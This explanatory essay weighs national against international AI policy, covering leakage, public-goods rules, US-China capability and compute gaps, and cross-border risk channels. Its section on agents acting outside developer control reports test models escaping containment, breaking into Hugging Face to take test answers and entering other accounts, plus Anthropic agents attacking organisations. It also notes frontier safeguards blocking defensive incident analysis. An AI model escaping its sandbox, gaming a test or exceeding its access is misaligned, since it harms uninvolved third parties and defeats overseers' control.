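# National or International AI Policy: Uneven Development, Cross-Border Risk and the Limits of Acting Alone

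## The argument for international policy, stated step by step

A unilateral AI policy is a rule or restraint that one country adopts without waiting for others to match it. Under an international policy, several countries agree on a rule and on some way of holding each other to it. Much of the dispute over which kind suits advanced AI is about one argument: several countries are building the technology at once and some of its harms cross borders, so a restriction in one country achieves little while the others carry on.

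Suppose a mid-sized country has one company that trains large models, and its parliament bans the training of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The law sets its limit in compute, the processing power used to train and run models, because most compute comes from specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can measure a model's ability. The company stops, but training continues in the United States and China. A year later, people in the country are using newer American and Chinese models online or downloading open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models. If a criminal gang uses one of these models to break into a hospital's computers, the ban will not have prevented it.

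The ban stopped one company, but most notable AI models are developed in other countries. As a rough guide, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives American developers 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2%. Models can count as notable for record test scores, very wide use or very high training costs, among other criteria. The mid-sized country's share is some part of the remaining 11%, which covers every other country. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman wrote in 2023, in a passage quoted in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the most interest have the least leverage.

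### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Several countries build AI, at different speeds, and none of them needs another's permission.
2. Some of the harms fall on people outside the country where developers built the system.
3. A national rule binds the people and firms under that country's jurisdiction and nobody else.
4. The rule may also push some of the restricted activity towards countries that lack it.
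5. So a national restriction cuts these risks by less than the amount of activity it stops at home would suggest.

The claim about harms abroad rests on the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Bengio and colleagues cite AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, where the harm falls on the victims and never appears in the developer's accounts. A spillover is an externality that crosses a border, so that one country's AI activity helps or harms people in other countries. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a security breach in a globally integrated AI system that sets off failures around the world. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state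 that adopts it, because people can reach AI products across borders and because accidents and misuse have effects across borders. The hospital in the example illustrates this problem.

Public debate often confuses the claim that a national rule doesn't bind other countries with the claim that it causes leakage. In the example, American and Chinese labs would have trained their models with or without the ban, so the ban failed to stop them but didn't cause anything they did. Leakage is the share of an activity cut at home that reappears abroad because of the cut. If the company moves its training run to a data centre in a country with looser rules, that is leakage through regulatory arbitrage. It is also leakage if the company closes, its engineers take jobs in California and its customers buy from their new employer, even though no firm has moved. Someone who points out that "China will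 keep building" has shown that the rule doesn't bind China, but not that any activity leaked.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises: that national policy is not enough, that it is of little value, and that it does harm. A bit of arithmetic keeps them apart. Let *s* be the share of the total risk that comes from the activity the ban stops, *L* the leakage, and *r* the riskiness of a unit of that activity abroad compared with at home. The ban then lowers the total risk by

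*s* × (1 − *L* × *r*).

Suppose the mid-sized country's company accounts for 4% of the risk (the figures are illustrative). Even with no leakage, the ban removes 4% and leaves 96%. National policy is therefore not enough, and this conclusion requires only that others are building AI, that harms cross borders and that the ban doesn't bind foreigners.

The claim that a national restriction is "of little value" needs further support. For a small country, a small *s* is enough. If half the activity leaks to places that are equally careful, the ban removes 2% of the risk, and few parliaments would give up an industry for that. This reasoning doesn't apply to a leading country. If its developers account for 60% of the risk and half of the activity leaks, its restriction still removes 30%. Anyone who says that an American restriction would be worthless therefore has to argue that leakage is close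 to total, or that rivals would reach the same capability so soon afterwards that the restriction gained no useful time.

The ban does harm only if *L* × *r* is greater than one. If half the activity leaks and the new hosts are three times as careless, the 4% cut becomes a 2% increase. Another argument for the same conclusion has little to do with leakage. It holds that a country which falls behind loses military security, or its say over how others use the technology, and that this loss outweighs any gain in safety. That may be true, but it is a further premise about power and needs its own evidence.

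### One argument, two opposite uses

Some people go from these premises to a treaty and others to no regulation at all.

The treaty proposals include *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement under which a coalition of states would restrict frontier development, as well as research that contributes to it or could undermine verification. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on a similar plan. States would prohibit training above a compute threshold, track chips so that new ones reach only monitored data centres, and accept international verification so that each could be confident the others were complying. The prohibitions would still be domestic law in every country, but under the treaty the mid-sized country would know that its rivals had passed the same ban.

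The London policy institute Chatham House reports that opponents of an AI slowdown or moratorium often cite the race between the United States and China. It also reports that the US administration's AI Action Plan was meant to shield industry from hard regulation. Ho and colleagues noticed in 2023 that people were using national competitiveness as an argument against AI rules, and they expected this pressure to grow as the technology improved.

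Both camps agree that a restriction adopted by one country alone loses much of its effect. They disagree about whether governments could reach an agreement and verify compliance. The blogger Scott Alexander satirizes how seldom the debate gets that far in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. In this dialogue, one speaker keeps proposing a verified agreement with China, and the other keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be suicidal. Alexander's point is that almost nobody asks for a unilateral pause, and he quotes the activist group PauseAI: "We are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty". The dialogue makes the opponent foolish, so the exchange is easier to win. A better opponent would ask whether China would sign and whether it would cheat, and the supporter of a pause in the dialogue grants that these are fair worries.

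Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both powers at present, since the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights. If that is right, a government that accepts every premise and wants a treaty must still decide what to do at home in the meantime. The premises don't determine that choice. In particular, they don't imply that the government shouldn't regulate, because a 30% cut in a serious risk is worth having even if a treaty would have cut it by 90%.

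### When one country's effort counts

The formula above adds up risk across countries, but not all risks combine that way. The economics of public goods offers a better account. People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and the supplier typically cannot exclude anyone from it. Whiteside (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light serves every ship that passes. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the idea to protection from AI accidents and misuse. The familiar problem with such goods is free-riding, where each party benefits while leaving the cost to others.

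Economists had usually assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. Sometimes the supply equals the smallest contribution, and sometimes it equals the largest, as when many people search for a cure and one success serves everybody. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorted the problems of states in the same way, into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives examples. Slowing climate change is an aggregate effort, and can succeed without Monaco or Montenegro because they emit so little. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, since the disease survives if any one country fails. Deflecting an asteroid is a single best effort, since it takes only one country with the right missile.

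The rule decides whose effort makes a difference. Suppose three countries put in 8, 3 and 1 units of care, and one of them adds two more:

| Country that adds two units | Sum (was 12) | Best effort (was 8) | Weakest link (was 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one at 8 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| The one at 3 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| The one at 1 | 14 | 8 | 3 |

The mid-sized country with the ban is the one at 3. Its extra care adds fully to the sum but does not change the result under the other two rules.

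Blomquist and colleagues give an AI example of each. Shared standards for assessing model safety work by summation, because each country that adopts them leaves developers fewer places to avoid them. Unsafe development is a weakest-link risk, because a dangerous system from any one place could endanger everyone. (Open-weight release is perhaps the clearest example. Once a developer anywhere has published a model that gives real help with building a weapon, other developers cannot undo the release, however careful they are.) A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, would be a best-effort case, since everyone could use the method once someone had found it.

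So the case against acting alone is strongest for weakest-link risks and weakest for best efforts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports the second point, noting that even unilateral safety research could make every country's practices safer. A parliament that can do nothing about the least careful lab abroad might still fund research which that lab ends up using. But a government may hesitate to share such research with its rivals because of what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox", in which work that helps people understand how a model works can also help them build a more powerful one.

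Hirshleifer's main result is that, compared with the ordinary sum, voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule and by more under the best-effort rule, which makes weakest links less worrying than usually thought. Where the smallest contribution sets the level for all, a party that shirks immediately lowers its own protection and cannot rely on others to make up for it, whereas if one success is enough, everyone can hope that someone else will pay for it. If all governments feared the same AI catastrophe equally, then, each would have good reason to be careful even without a treaty. But the incentive works only on a party that wants the protection and can afford it, and a government that thinks the danger is a fantasy will set the level for the rest. Under the best-effort rule, Blomquist and colleagues point out, a state may gain so much from the result that it pays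 the full cost regardless of what others do.

### Where the argument came from

The objection that others will continue if one country stops is decades older than the present AI industry. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued that advances in automation bring such a competitive advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. If he was right, treaties would fail along with national laws, so advocates of a treaty can use his argument against acting alone but must reject his claim that governments could not stop progress together.

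In 2021, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum stated the idea more carefully when they reviewed the literature on AI races in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that races are dangerous when each competitor's interest in speed diverges from the common interest in safety. They did not find races dangerous in themselves, and thought they might even bring useful systems sooner.

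The argument reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, when more than a thousand people, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter on AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter called on companies to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bill Gates replied within days: "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." In a longer version of his reply, printed by Fast Company Middle East, he also wondered who exactly was supposed to stop and whether every country would agree to. Gates had an interest in the matter, because Microsoft, which he co-founded, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. His question was still fair, because the letter could not bind companies that ignored it.

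Developers have since given the same reply about themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among actors who "individually wish, or claim to wish," to slow down and spend more on safety, but who say they cannot because the others would overtake them. "Or claim to wish" is a sensible hedge, since a company that wants to slow down would give the same excuse as one that only wants credit for wanting to.

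### The questions in order

A government weighing a ban like the one in the example can test the argument in steps. It first needs to know how far apart countries are, because a lead of two years calls for a different policy than a lead of two months. Next, it has to separate the risks that cross borders from those that don't, since only the former could need a treaty. For the cross-border risks, it can then estimate how much of a national restriction's effect would be lost to other countries, and how much time the leading country could gain by slowing down alone. National law can also change what people do abroad, and a government should find out how far that influence reaches before it agrees to limit its own freedom to act. It can then consider how much sovereignty it would give up under common rules. Finally, for the risks that remain, it can choose an international arrangement and judge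 whether countries would keep to it.

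## Measuring how far apart countries are

A country can be ahead in AI in at least four ways. It may have the most capable models, the most compute, the widest use of AI across its economy, or the government best able to test models and enforce rules on them. Countries rank differently on these measures. The United States leads by years on compute but only by months on models, China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and Britain tests models that foreign companies build. For a government considering restrictions on development, model capability matters most, because the gap in months between its country's models and a rival's is a rough guide to how long the rival would need to catch up.

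### Counting the lag in months

Analysts measure a lag by taking the follower's best model and finding the day when the leader first had one that scored as high. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He used the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis places models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, with 337 points. The American company Anthropic had reached that level 93 days earlier with Claude Fable 5.1, and its newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

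A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. The lag was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It had grown to 64 days by 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. If no other Chinese lab released anything better in that time, the lag would grow from 52 days to about 234 and average a little under five months. News stories tend to appear on release day, when the lag is shortest.

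Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score, the Capabilities Index. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. This partly overlaps with the comparison between countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Amazon's Ergo is American and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. To get that figure, it recalculated its index many times on resampled test results and used a generous rule, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.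 If an open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

The American government has its own estimate. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April and put it eight months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

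*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. The closest American match for DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, then eight months old.

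### Why the estimates disagree

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them use questions that developers cannot look up. The two models were nearly level on competition mathematics (97% against 100% on one contest). On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, however, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern for open models in general, which lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the public tests. If so, the private tests are a better guide to how well a model handles work it was not tuned for.

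The argument over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much the measured gap between countries depends on the choice of test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, and that the new model might have wiped it out. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put the gap at about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which leans towards everyday office and coding tasks. The gap was four to five months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Moonshot had published 35 results of its own, of which 24 covered images or agentic work (tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself) and none covered hacking.

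Kimi K3 did badly at hacking. A week after the announcement, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A government worried about break-ins at hospitals would learn more from that one success than from any estimate of how many months the model lags, because a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

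Gaps in points or percentages are even harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models within 2.7% of each other. The same month, CAISI found a lag of eight months. Both can be true, since a small difference in score may take a long time to close. These gaps can also change quickly. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index, which is why Raschka used the other index.

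All these figures date the frontier by publicly known models. Anthropic's staff had the model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, the company announced it on 7 April, and it released a public model of about the same strength, Fable 5, on 9 June. Dating that level of ability by public release therefore puts it 105 days after its first use inside the company, though scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the one Anthropic later announced. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American labs test theirs for longer before release, which would make the published lags too short by perhaps a month.

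| Who estimated it, and for when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | 1.5 to 5 months, depending on the index |
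| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |

### Compute

The gap in compute is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, the country's biggest designer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used chip sales to infer which chips the buildings were likely to contain. They estimate that the working part of the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip from the United States that analysts use as a unit, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as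 much computing power.

The gap can also be measured in months. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. That put Horinger about 27 months behind in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 only in early 2028. Even if it already held that many in November 2026, it was at least 21 months behind, because the record passed that level by February 2025. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger, but that would hardly change the gap.

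*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems, gave the United States about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15%, with Britain, Germany and Japan far behind. Those shares are from early 2025 and leave out systems that their owners haven't disclosed. More recent figures on chip production also show a wide gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. China also has foreign chips, some of them smuggled. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. That would put China's total near two million H100 equivalents, less than twice what a single site, Colossus 2, holds now.

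China's models are nevertheless only months behind, so model quality must depend on more than compute. Chinese labs also rent chips abroad and learn from the leader's models, partly through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Compute matters more once a model exists, because running it for millions of users, or as thousands of automated researchers, takes far more chips than matching its test scores. A follower can therefore be three months behind on the best single model and years behind on how much work its models can do. China is stronger in electricity. TIME notes that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, though it lacks the chips to take full advantage of this.

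### Use, testing and enforcement

Adoption is the measure on which China, the follower, has the best claim to lead. Evidence of adoption includes surveys of people and firms and counts of installed machines. According to Fortune's (2026) report on the Stanford index, China leads every other country in industrial robots, AI patents and AI publications. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, argues that this advantage reinforces itself. Chinese factories use open models and produce data that nobody else has, and those data improve the next generation of industrial systems. This process does not need the newest chips, so limits on training compute might not slow it.

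Everyday use of AI is distributed differently from AI development. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country can have one of the highest rates of use without training any large model. This matters for policy because rules on AI use affect the most activity where use is widest.

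A state's capacity to test and regulate is harder to measure, but the two government evaluations show what it requires. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented advanced chips, using tests it had built and kept private. Any state with the money and staff could do the same with a model whose weights are public. Closed models are harder to test. For the hacking tests, the American models ran with their safeguards switched off so that testers could see what they could do, and that normally requires the developer's cooperation. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the two institutes tested it, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests. Britain and the United States can therefore check at least some of what developers tell them, which a government with a strict law but no testers cannot do.

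### Four groups of countries

These measures sort countries into a leader, followers, holders of a key input, and countries that use AI but build no frontier models. A restriction on development works differently in each group.

Every frontier model has been American, so a US restriction slows the frontier, as well as whatever other countries learn from those models. But if American labs had stopped on 3 December 2026, anyone could still have downloaded a model as strong as the best public one of early September, and Chinese labs would have kept improving it.

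On present figures, China is the only follower, meaning a country that trails by months rather than years. scaling01 leaves Europe out of the comparison because Europe has the money and talent but has not seriously competed. A Chinese restriction would not move the frontier, but it would change what the rest of the world can download. Without Chinese models, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Amazon's, 177 days behind the frontier instead of 93. A Chinese restriction could therefore have delayed a risk that comes from open weights by up to 84 days, while an American ban on closed models would not have affected that risk.

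The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control inputs that other countries need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, and Japanese firms supply essential chemicals and equipment. The Dutch parliament could disrupt chip production around the world by stopping ASML from selling machines, whereas banning the training of frontier models would have almost no effect. Shortages of these inputs can be severe. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, so the power that comes from controlling an input may not last.

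Most countries belong to the last group, and the mid-sized country whose ban stopped a single company belongs there too in practice. It can still regulate how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, and it can learn to test the AI it imports. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London, but Epoch counts the company as American. A British restriction on development could reach some frontier work, though Google could then move that work elsewhere.

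### A range for the lead

The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, while most published lags measure the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on some index and gains 16 points a year. The follower is then six months behind, but if it gains only 12 points a year, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present score.

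In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 11 months after Anthropic announced it, or after about eight and a half months if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend. Moonshot seems to have done it sooner. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5, which is about as strong as Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index six and a half months after the announcement and eight months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. The real interval may have been longer, because the comparison mixes two indexes and Kimi might do worse on private tests.

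A reasonable range for the American lead over China in late 2026 is three to nine months, with six as the central value. The low end is Raschka's figure for December. The high end is CAISI's eight months, plus one month to account for models that American labs had not yet released. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the most that Chinese models may fall behind. The lead could grow beyond that, since Moonshot expects 12 months or more between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing. For hacking, it is safer to assume a lead of six to nine months, because Kimi K3 trailed by more than its general scores suggested.

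## Sorting AI risks by whether they cross borders

A rival country's progress matters for some AI risks but not others. If a school lets pupils hand in essays written by a chatbot, the pupils learn just as little whether Chinese models are three months behind American ones or nine. But if a gang uses a Chinese model to break into a hospital's computers, the rules that the hospital's own government sets for AI developers could not have prevented the attack.

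Three questions help to tell such risks apart:

1. By what channel does the harm travel from the country where somebody causes it to the country where people suffer it?
2. How much of the harm falls abroad?
3. Can the receiving country block it?

It is tempting to stop once it is clear that the harm falls abroad, but the receiving country's ability to block it matters just as much. Let *a* be the share of the harm that falls abroad and *b* the share of that foreign harm which the receiving countries can block with their own laws and defences. The part that only the source country or an agreement can deal with is

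*a* × (1 − *b*).

Suppose one American company runs a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, another publishes a model that criminals use for fraud, and 90% of the harm from each occurs abroad (the figures are illustrative). If foreign governments can block four fifths of the chatbot's harm in their countries, the harm that remains abroad is 18% of the original total. If they can block only a tenth of the published model's harm, the figure is 81%. Both risks cross borders to the same degree, but the case for a treaty is much stronger for the published model.

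Many countries can have the same problem without it being a cross-border problem. Every education ministry may be worrying about chatbots and homework, and they may learn from each other, but each can act without waiting for the rest.

The evidence also differs a great deal between risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to a catastrophe into steps, such as an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover. It argues that each step needs its own evidence, and that support for one step is not support for the whole path. Asking for separate evidence is also useful for smaller harms, since people often cite a harm that has happened as proof of a much larger one that has not.

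### Published weights and remote access

AI reaches foreign users either as a file they can keep or as a service they have to connect to, and governments have far more power over the service.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them. A receiving country could make downloading the model a crime, but a gang already planning to hack a hospital is unlikely to be deterred by that law. The country can still protect the likely targets.

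Model weights spread across borders, but how much harm they do there is much less certain. Misuse of these models is hard to trace, so there might be few proven cases even if misuse were common. In tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network despite its safeguards, but this doesn't show how often criminals use such models.

With remote access, the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off users, and a foreign government can order internet providers to block the whole service without a treaty or the developer's agreement. In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised fake images of others without their consent.

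A block of this kind works well when the victim is the user, but less well for fake images, because someone in a country where Grok is still available can make an image of an Indonesian woman and post it online. Indonesia then has to find the image, or a culprit who lives under another country's law. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images as well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

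### Cyberattack and engineered pathogens

In an AI-assisted cyberattack, the attacker, the victim and the developer of the model may be in three different countries. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Attackers' use of AI has therefore been observed, but the claim that AI will raise the total damage from cyberattacks is still partly a forecast.

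The receiving country can block some of these attacks by repairing its software and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach. How many it can block depends on its money and staff, so a model that is a nuisance to one country may be a serious danger to another.

The risk from a pathogen engineered with AI's help crosses borders in two stages. The attacker gets information from a published model or a remote one, and the disease then travels with the people it infects. A very high share of the harm would fall on other countries. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a pandemic began there and struck all countries equally, about 96% of the victims would live elsewhere. Other governments could prepare vaccines and close their borders for a time, but this is a weakest-link risk because they could not inspect the laboratory where the pandemic started.

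The evidence that AI would make such an attack more likely is thinner than the evidence on hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the models would help. It is also unclear how much practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, still hold an attacker back. Of all the channels, this one could cause the most harm abroad, yet the evidence for it is among the weakest.

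### Shared software and financial systems

Harm can also spread without an attacker. A few models, mostly American and Chinese, now underpin applications in health care, finance and education. Bengio and colleagues point out that a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. If banks in ten countries use the same model to detect fraudulent payments, a trick that deceives it in one country will probably work in the other nine.

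A bank regulator can reduce this risk at home by requiring banks to be able to work without the model or switch to another. Switching may help less than it seems to, because separately developed models appear to process information in similar ways and the replacement may have the same weakness. The reliance on a few models and some of the similarities between them have been observed, but a failure that brings down services in many countries at once is a forecast based on those facts.

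### Agents that act outside the developer's control

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company whose website lets developers around the world share models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire break-in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it had never intended to release.

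OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. For the test, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks, switched off the filters it uses in its public products, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, broke in and took them.

The models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its service credentials. They also entered four accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI's review found a few more accounts that models had entered during other tests. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion with help from its own AI tools. The team found no sign that anyone had altered Hugging Face's public models and datasets. If the agents had altered them, the damage could have spread to users in any country, much as a fault in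 a shared model would.

The case also shows that published weights can benefit users in other countries. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from China.

Some experts objected to headlines that called the agent "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who thinks the agent simply cheated: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." That is a fair correction to stories about a machine turning on its makers, and it matters for how developers should prevent a repeat. It matters less to victims such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test and had to deal with the intrusion whatever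 its cause.

It is unclear whether this harm crossed a border. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, and OpenAI did not say which four other services were involved or where they were. The incident therefore proves that a test inside one company can harm outsiders, but not that this one harmed anyone abroad. However, the models targeted Hugging Face for what it might be storing, and the same reason could have led them to attack a company in Paris.

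Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Claude model reached the internet during Anthropic's tests and attacked three organisations, and that the European Commission has asked both companies whether any victims were in the EU. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing, according to Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

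These incidents happened after December 2025, when the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* ends. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. By July 2026, models had escaped from a test environment and broken into a well-defended company. But people could still regain control. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, there is now direct evidence of an initial failure that affected outsiders, but none of a failure that people could not stop.

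### Pressure on rivals to cut safety

Through the last channel, one country's activity changes how cautious another country thinks it can be. If an American company skips a month of testing and gains customers, a Chinese company may do the same, exposing people to two poorly tested models. Governments can react in the same way. Bengio and colleagues write that a country may face a trade-off between safety measures and progress in AI, particularly if it perceives that other countries are not adopting comparable measures. A government that underestimates its rival's caution may therefore cut its own safety rules unnecessarily.

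Sienicki and Sienicki treat competitive deployment as a separate route to catastrophe, alongside misuse, failures within organisations and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Unlike the other routes, it harms a country through its own government's choice to relax its rules when a rival does. In principle, the government can block this spillover completely by keeping its standards, though it may then lose business or military advantage.

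The evidence for this channel is mostly incentives and developers' statements that they cannot slow down alone, which may be excuses. Better evidence would be records showing which planned safety tests a company dropped after a competitor's release. Without such records, it is reasonable to believe that the pressure exists, but hard to say how much it reduces safety.

### Risks that national rules can handle

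For many harms, the people who cause them, the victims and the authorities that can stop them are all in one country. In hiring discrimination, for example, the software that ranks applicants may be American, but the employer using it is a local firm and the rejected applicant can go to a local court. Whatever other parliaments do, the national parliament can make the employer responsible for the result and require tests of the software before anyone uses it. If the developer refuses to supply the information needed for those tests, employers can stop buying the product.

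Schools are even easier to regulate, because the state often runs them. An education authority can decide which tools teachers use and how pupils sit their exams. It cannot control what pupils do at home, but a treaty on frontier models would not change that either.

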